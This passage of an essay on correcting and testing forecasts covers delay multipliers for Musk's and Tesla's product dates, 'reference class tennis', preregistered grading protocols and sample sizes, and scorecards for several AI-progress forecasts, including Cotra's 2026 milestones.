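Musk told the 2018 meeting that what he predicts "pretty much always happens, but not exactly on the time frame". Anyone who corrects a forecast only by multiplying its lead time also assumes that the predicted event will eventually happen.

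Letem světem Applem's *Elon Musk sliboval milion robotaxi i Teslu za 25 000 dolarů* (2026) lists several Tesla products that had not arrived by July 2026, including a $25,000 car due in about 2023 and a new Roadster, which Tesla unveiled in 2017 and promised for 2020. Doubling the Roadster's three-year lead time gives 2023, which has passed, and tripling it gives 2026. At some point, asking whether these products will ever arrive becomes more useful than raising the multiplier again.

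The chance that an event never happens can be estimated separately from the multiplier. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of never happening, and otherwise typically takes twice as long as forecast, with the same scatter as before. The chance that it happens by the doubled date is then 40%, not 50%. That chance reaches 50% at 2.6 times the predicted lead time, so a three-year forecast becomes nearly eight years. If the chance of "never" is 50% or more, the chance that the event has happened never reaches 50%.

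Leaving out the chance of failure does little harm for goals that people nearly always reach. CleanTechnica's article on Munster notes that Tesla's first three cars all arrived late, and SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in 2022 that the company had achieved everything it wanted to, though never on time. But these goals had already been reached, so they can't show how often goals that are still open will fail.

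### Reference class tennis

Even with real data, people can disagree about which past cases are relevant. Here, for example, is Musk's three-year forecast about AI in space, adjusted with ratios from five different sets of past events.

| Past events | Typical or average ratio | Three years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's factories and cars | 0.96 | 2.9 years |
| Public-sector IT projects | 1.24 | 3.7 years |
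| Nuclear power stations | 1.65 | 5.0 years |
| First Falcon 1 launch | 2.9 | 8.6 years |
| Musk's first date for full self-driving | At least 3.3 | At least 9.9 years |

A supporter can argue that an orbital data centre is a kind of factory, while a critic can argue that it belongs with self-driving because nobody has built one. Each can respond to the other's reference class by proposing a new one, which is why people call this "reference class tennis".

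The dispute is partly about what "outside view" means. LessWrong's *Outside view* defines it as another name for reference class forecasting. In its example, a group of Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. The inside view, as Collins explains in *The outside view*, is an estimate built from the details of the case.

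Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that people had begun to use "outside view" for many things other than comparison with a reference class. His list includes extending a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting claims that sound weird, and adjusting a forecast for a suspected bias. His impression, not based on a count, was that only about 20% of the uses he met involved a reference class.

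Kokotajlo likes reference classes and doesn't object to most of the other methods people call "the outside view", but he argues that studies showing the value of base rates make these other methods sound better supported than they are. For example, someone who thinks their community expects AI too soon might move their own date later and call this the outside view, even though they chose the size of the change by intuition and may have ignored biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo recommends naming the specific method instead. In one of his examples of good wording, someone doubles their timeline because things usually take longer than people expect, calls that "good enough for now", and admits they should look for data.

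One commenter on the post worried that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" and choose whichever class gave the answer they wanted. The commenter proposed treating an argument as only an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from one another. By that standard, comparing AI in space with car factories or self-driving is only an analogy.

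Another commenter defended the outside view, arguing that people in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments could also choose from many reference classes for each question, and this didn't seem to cause serious problems. The commenter accepted that the problem could be much worse on other kinds of questions, and liked the suggestion to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". In practice, that would mean showing several reference classes, as in the table, and explaining why one deserves more weight.

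### No correction is a multiplier of 1

The strongest argument for using a rough multiplier is that keeping the original date amounts to choosing a multiplier of 1, which the record already contradicts if the forecaster is known to be late. The UK Treasury takes this view of public projects. Its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* tells departments without good evidence to use the best available data while they collect data for future estimates.

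A guessed multiplier can be well off and still be better than no correction. On the log scale, a multiplier above 1 reduces the average squared error if the forecaster's true typical ratio is greater than the multiplier's square root. Small corrections are therefore much safer than large ones: a multiplier of 1.3 helps if the true ratio is above 1.14, but a multiplier of 2 helps only if it is above 1.41, and a multiplier of 3 only if it is above 1.73.

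Doubling is a poor default for construction. Of the ten project types in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's table, only nuclear power, rail and dams have average ratios above 1.41. Doubling would therefore make the dates less accurate for at least seven types.

The argument also requires knowing which way the forecaster errs. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts were as likely to be early as late, so a multiplier of 1 is a sensible starting point for a technology forecaster with no record.

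### Using a multiplier when data are thin

Someone with little data can still make a correction that other people can check. They should call the multiplier a guess, give a range, and state its source, even if that is only a colleague's habit or three remembered projects. They should also apply the multiplier to every forecast of the same kind.

For example, an investor might write on 1 December 2026: "I multiply the time left until each of this company's launch dates by 1.5, which is a guess from four launches I remember. The right number could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5. I also give each product a 10% chance of never launching." A launch date three years away then becomes June 2031, with a range from December 2029 to June 2034, if the product launches at all. That range covers only the uncertainty about the typical delay, so a single launch could easily fall outside it.

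The investor should record both the company's original date and the corrected one for every launch, even when the correction seems unnecessary. As products launch, the investor can calculate the log error of both dates and see which has been closer on average. The investor should keep overdue products on the list as open forecasts, and can compare the share cancelled with the 10%.

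## How should a test be designed before the outcomes are known?

The test should be preregistered. Before anyone knows the outcomes, the grader publishes the questions, the rules for collecting data and the planned analysis, usually in a public registry that records the date. Otherwise, an investor who starts a list of launch dates in December 2026 could bias the test by waiting until 2030 to decide which launches to count.

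### What preregistration prevents

Small choices can change a result a lot. In Musk's record, using a start date of 2019 instead of 2016 for self-driving lowered the p-value from about 8% to about 1%. A grader with three reasonable ways to draw the domains, two rules for start dates, two readings of vague wording and three rules for exclusions has 36 possible analyses. Even if the domains don't really differ, about two of the 36 will be significant by chance, and a grader who already knows which forecasts failed may well pick one of them.

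Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) argue in *The preregistration revolution* that researchers should commit to an analysis before seeing the outcomes. A p-value is hard to interpret unless readers know how many tests the researcher might have run. Counting the tests actually run isn't enough, because an honest researcher who ran only one might have chosen a different one if the data had been different. Hindsight adds to the problem, since people who know an outcome tend to think they would have predicted it. For example, a critic who learns that the software ran late may sincerely remember having always thought software was the forecaster's weak subject.

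The evidence that preregistration works in practice is mixed. Nosek and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few experiments to show that it makes results more reproducible. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often calculated the sample size they needed. But they reported just as many positive results, and we would expect fewer if preregistration had stopped researchers from hunting for significance.

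Vague plans may be part of the reason. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from economics trials and found that registrations often had no analysis plan, or too little detail to constrain the researchers. In the working-paper version, Brodeur and Cook report that registration alone made no meaningful difference to p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result), but that studies with a complete plan had significantly less of it.

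*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration isn't necessary for valid statistical inference and can harm it. Some methods account for flexible choices without registration, such as repeating the search for domain boundaries on shuffled data. But this works only if the grader can list every boundary they would have considered, which is hard to do honestly once the outcomes are known.

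### A protocol for one forecaster and three domains

Suppose a forecaster runs a company that builds rockets, writes software and opens factories. The claim to test is that her software dates are worse than her rocket dates. The grader registers these rules before 1 January 2027.

1. A collector copies every dated forecast she makes in earnings calls, press releases and posts on her own account from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029. A forecast counts if the event is six months to three years away and outsiders will be able to check it.
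2. A fixed table turns wording into dates. "In 2028" becomes 30 June 2028, for example, and "by the end of 2028" becomes 31 December. The collector leaves out "not before" forecasts.
3. Within a month of each forecast, two people who see only its wording assign it to a domain, according to what the company has to deliver. The program that lands a rocket is therefore software. If they disagree, the forecast counts towards the overall average but not towards any domain.
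4. All forecasts about the same event get the same event number, and the main analysis uses only the first. A reworded goal gets its own start date but keeps the event number, and the original stays open until something meets the original wording.
5. Also within that month, the collector writes down what would count as the event, which source will settle it, and which source to use if the first one disappears.
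6. Two outside graders separately record whether and when each event happened. They see the criteria but not the predicted dates, so they can't be lenient about a near miss. A third grader settles disagreements.
7. Grading takes place on 31 December 2030, however the results look by then.
8. The main measure is the log ratio. Open forecasts stay in the analysis as censored observations. Cancelled projects count as open until the grading date, and the grader also reports their number in each domain.
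9. The model is the survival model described earlier, with terms for the predicted lead and for two of the three domains.
10. The smallest difference worth acting on is a factor of 1.5.

The model in the ninth rule is

ln(actual lead) = *a* + *b* × ln(predicted lead) + *c* × (1 for software) + *d* × (1 for factories) + scatter

The main result is eᶜ, the typical ratio for software divided by the typical ratio for rockets, for forecasts of the same length. The plan also has to state the assumed shape of the scatter, here a bell curve, because that choice affects the result when many events are still open.

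Choosing a factor of 1.5 is a judgment about how large a difference between domains would change a plan. If work forecast to take 12 months typically takes 23, that factor could mean 19 months for rockets and 28 for software. The grader also sets the verdicts in advance, using the first row that applies.

| 95% confidence interval for eᶜ | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely between 0.67 and 1.5 | Any difference is too small to act on |
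| Entirely above 1 or entirely below 1 | The domains differ |
| Anything else | Undecided |

The third verdict keeps a grader from treating a weak result as proof that the domains are the same.

### Checking that the graders agree

Two graders can agree often just by luck. Suppose they grade 100 forecasts, agree on 85, and each decide that 60 of the events have happened. If they had decided at random in those proportions, they would have agreed 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

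(0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The graders should practise on old forecasts that aren't part of the test. If kappa is below a registered minimum, such as 0.7, in any domain, the collector should rewrite the criteria. If the graders agree well on rockets but badly on software, the two domains don't yet have the same standard. Kappa measures only agreement on whether an event happened, so the grader should also report how far apart the two recorded dates typically are.

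### How many forecasts the test needs

With the standard deviation of 0.8 used earlier, detecting a 1.5-fold difference between two domains with 80% power requires about 61 resolved forecasts in each. If half the events will still be open on the grading date, the forecaster has to make about 120 forecasts per domain, or about 360 across three domains.

The figure of 120 is cautious because forecasts still open at the grading date also provide information. If the log ratios follow the bell curve exactly and the grading date cuts every forecast off at about the median ratio, 75 forecasts per domain would be enough. Relying on the smaller number would be unwise because it assumes that the unseen half of the waits fit the curve.

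With 61 resolved forecasts in each domain, the confidence interval runs from the estimate divided by 1.33 to the estimate multiplied by 1.33. If the two domains are really identical, the verdict will be "too small to act on" about 60% of the time, "undecided" about 35%, and a false alarm 5%.

These numbers apply to the one comparison named in advance, software against rockets. Testing all three pairs with a Bonferroni correction would take about 82 resolved forecasts per domain.

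### When one person can't make that many

Hardly anyone makes 120 forecasts a year about separate events. The New York Times reporters found 602 goals in 15 years of Musk's statements, or about 40 a year, and many of those were repeats.

One option is to pool forecasters. Ten people who each make 12 forecasts per domain would supply the 120, as long as they forecast different events. The model then needs a term for each person, so that someone who is late about everything doesn't distort the comparison. The result would show whether software runs later than rockets on average for people like these, but one of the ten could still have the opposite pattern.

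Another option is to ask for shorter-term forecasts, such as the dates of the next few engine tests or software releases, which resolve within months. But a correction learned from them may not suit a three-year forecast, because the ratio of actual to predicted time can change as the predicted time gets longer.

The grader can also report an interval without a verdict. With 15 resolved forecasts in each domain and an observed factor of 1.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.7. The interval is still useful to someone who later combines it with other records.

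The choice between these options also belongs in the plan. Nosek and colleagues suggest registering a decision tree when a researcher can't foresee everything. For this test, one branch could be to report only the interval if fewer than 30 events in either domain have happened by the grading date.

### Running the analysis on simulated data

Before collecting data, the grader should run the whole analysis on simulated records where the right answer is known. A short program can create 1,000 records, each with 120 forecasts per domain, a standard deviation of 0.8 and a cut-off that leaves half the events open.

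If the program gives every domain the same typical ratio, about 50 of the 1,000 records should show a significant difference. A count from 36 to 64 is consistent with chance, but 150 would mean the analysis is faulty. If software ratios are 1.5 times as high as rocket ratios, at least 800 records should show a significant difference, and the estimates should centre on 1.5. A third set of records, in which every event is a year late and rocket forecasts tend to have shorter lead times, would test whether differences in lead time produce a false domain effect.

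Simulation also shows how much the test's power depends on the guess of 0.8 for the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is actually 1.0, a test with 61 resolved forecasts per domain has only about 61% power, and the grader would need 95 per domain. In a later paper, Nosek and his co-authors note that making decisions before an analysis takes practice. Simulated records are an easy way to practice.

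### Registering the multipliers as forecasts

*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates registering a prediction from registering an analysis plan. The protocol above is an analysis plan. The multipliers it produces are predictions about the next forecasts, and the grader should register them too.

Suppose that in January 2031 the grader has a common multiplier of 1.9 and partially pooled multipliers of 2.2 for rockets and 1.7 for software. The grader registers all three before the forecaster makes her next forecast, and applies them to every eligible forecast from then on. If she might react by announcing earlier dates, the grader can use a registry that keeps the entry private for a fixed time.

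Each new forecast then has three competing dates: the original, one adjusted by the common multiplier, and one adjusted by the domain multiplier. Comparing them only on events that have happened would favour the earliest dates, so the score has to include forecasts that are still open. One way to score each date is to treat it as the median of a bell curve on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and look up the probability of what the grader observed. Here is the calculation for a 12-month software forecast that is still open after 24 months.

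| Correction | Median wait (months) | Chance of waiting more than 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19% |
| Common multiplier (1.9) | 23 | 47% |
| Software multiplier (1.7) | 20 | 42% |

The common multiplier does best on this forecast. For an event that has happened, the grader instead uses the height of the curve at the actual wait. Each correction's score is the average of the logarithms of these numbers over all the new forecasts, and the best correction is the one with the highest score.

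The grader also has to state which result would mean dropping the multipliers. A reasonable rule is to drop the common multiplier if "no correction" has the better average after 30 new outcomes. If 1.9 is the right multiplier, this rule would drop it by chance only about 1% of the time.

The domain multipliers are much harder to judge because they differ so little from the common one. After 120 new outcomes, split evenly between rockets and software, domain multipliers that are exactly right would still score worse than the common one about 19% of the time. If the domains don't differ, the domain multipliers would score better about 19% of the time. The rule could be to go back to the common multiplier unless the domain multipliers are ahead after 120 outcomes. This will sometimes discard a real difference, but the forecast dates would barely change.

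### Looking at the results early

Checking the results every December and stopping as soon as the difference is significant makes a false alarm more likely. At the 5% level, the chance rises to about 11% with three equally spaced looks and about 14% with five. An earlier study, cited by van den Akker and colleagues, found that 43% of preregistered psychology studies had set a stopping rule in advance, compared with 2% of those that were not preregistered.

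The simplest rule is not to compare the domains before the grading date. If an early answer would be valuable, the plan can allow one comparison at the end of 2029, with early stopping only if the p-value is below 0.001. A final test at the usual 5% level then keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5.1%.

While the domain labels stay hidden, the grader can safely count how many forecasts have come in or measure the scatter of all the log ratios together. If there are too few forecasts or the scatter is wider than expected, the grader can extend the collection period and record the change and its date in the registry.

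### Records that already exist

Most people who want to test a forecaster already have a record to use and don't want to wait until 2030 for new outcomes. Nosek and colleagues argue that a researcher can still preregister a test on existing data if nobody has looked at the outcomes, but that partial knowledge of them puts the test in a grey area. Musk's record clearly falls in this grey area, because most people who would grade it already know that self-driving was late and the Shanghai factory was not.

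The grader can split the record, using half the events to decide on domains and exclusions, registering those decisions, and only then opening the other half to test them. All statements about an event have to go in the same half. Splitting requires twice as many resolved forecasts, about 122 per domain, and doesn't help much if the grader already remembers the outcomes in the sealed half.

Alternatively, an assistant can shuffle the outcomes among the forecasts before handing over the data. The grader can then see that one project took ten times as long as predicted and decide how to handle such cases without knowing the project's domain. In either case, the grader should disclose what they knew at the start.

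### Yearly surveys of AI forecasts

The yearly AI Digest survey is close to the protocol in some ways, since its questions and starting values were published and its forecasts were dated. For example, Cotra registered hers on 13 December 2024, according to Planned Obsolescence.

Epoch AI's account shows how measures can change after forecasts are made. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, so AI Digest couldn't resolve its question about persuasion. The makers of OSWorld, a test of computer use, changed most of its tasks in July. The OSWorld result also rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, which raises the pace ratio from 1.18 to 1.35. On FrontierMath, the later of the two starting scores came from OpenAI's own testing, while the final score came from Epoch AI's testing, which often gives lower scores. A plan can prevent some of these problems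 by naming a fixed version of each test and using the same tester at the start and the end.

AI Digest also let people add an 80% range to their forecasts, but fewer than 40% gave a valid one. Requiring a range would let a grader calculate where each result fell in the forecaster's distribution.

A yearly post on LessWrong by jessicata collects notable predictions about AI and grades the ones that have come due. Most of the predictions about 2025 were too optimistic about AI, but jessicata warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be the ones who expect fast progress. The grading criteria were written afterwards, and a reader disputed one of them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The post graded this "false in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the number of lines isn't a relevant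 measure, but the reader objected that Amodei probably meant lines of code. Another reader pointed out that the post had attached the year 2035 to a prediction that didn't contain it. With two graders and a rule for dates, these problems would probably have come up before publication.

### A scorecard with conditions for changing its verdicts

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2026), Edison graded eight predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, which argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Edison judged three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

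Unlike most scorecards, this one lists evidence that would change a verdict. Anyone can check later whether the "wrong" verdict, on the prediction that open-source models would fade, should return to "open". It would if, for example, export controls or computing costs pushed these models more than about 18 months behind the best proprietary ones for two generations in a row.

But only four of the eight predictions have such conditions, and none of the conditions would establish that a prediction was correct. The most important condition is also unfinished. Edison will mark the 2027 prediction wrong if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028, and plans to define "meaningful" before then. By late 2027, people will have a good idea which verdict each definition would produce, so Edison should define the term much sooner.

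A reader also disputed the "wrong" verdict, arguing that open-source models were still far behind. Edison agreed that "open source fades" and "proprietary models keep a lasting advantage" are separate claims, and that someone could think the first is wrong and the second is still unresolved. Splitting compound predictions before grading them would have avoided this dispute.

### Scoring forecasts five months early

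In mid-January 2026, Cotra named ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. On 13 August she scored all ten in Planned Obsolescence (2026) and concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. That pace would be an R of roughly 0.67 to 0.77.

She chose when to check her forecasts based on the results. A run of news about AI proving theorems convinced her that one of her harder forecasts, about AI writing a publishable mathematics paper, had already come true, so she checked the rest. Readers then told her that AI systems might not be able to explain their proofs well enough to write the paper. She called the forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

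Two AI models helped with the grading, and their answers sometimes differed. One rated it likely that an AI had already organised a child's birthday party without anyone reporting it, while the other rated this unlikely. Cotra leaned towards the second view and marked the task unclear.

Her ten forecasts don't clearly support the claim of faster progress. By 13 August, 60% of the forecast period had passed. If AI had been equally likely to complete each task on any remaining day, her probabilities imply that it should have completed between three and four of the ten by then. It had clearly completed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Counting the mathematics paper and a simple video game that AI had probably made raises the total to four. Mathematics looks ahead of her forecasts, but it accounts for only two of the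 ten tasks.

Cotra doubted that these results should make her mechanically raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones. She also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be done by 31 December. A count on that date will include the failures as well as the early successes.
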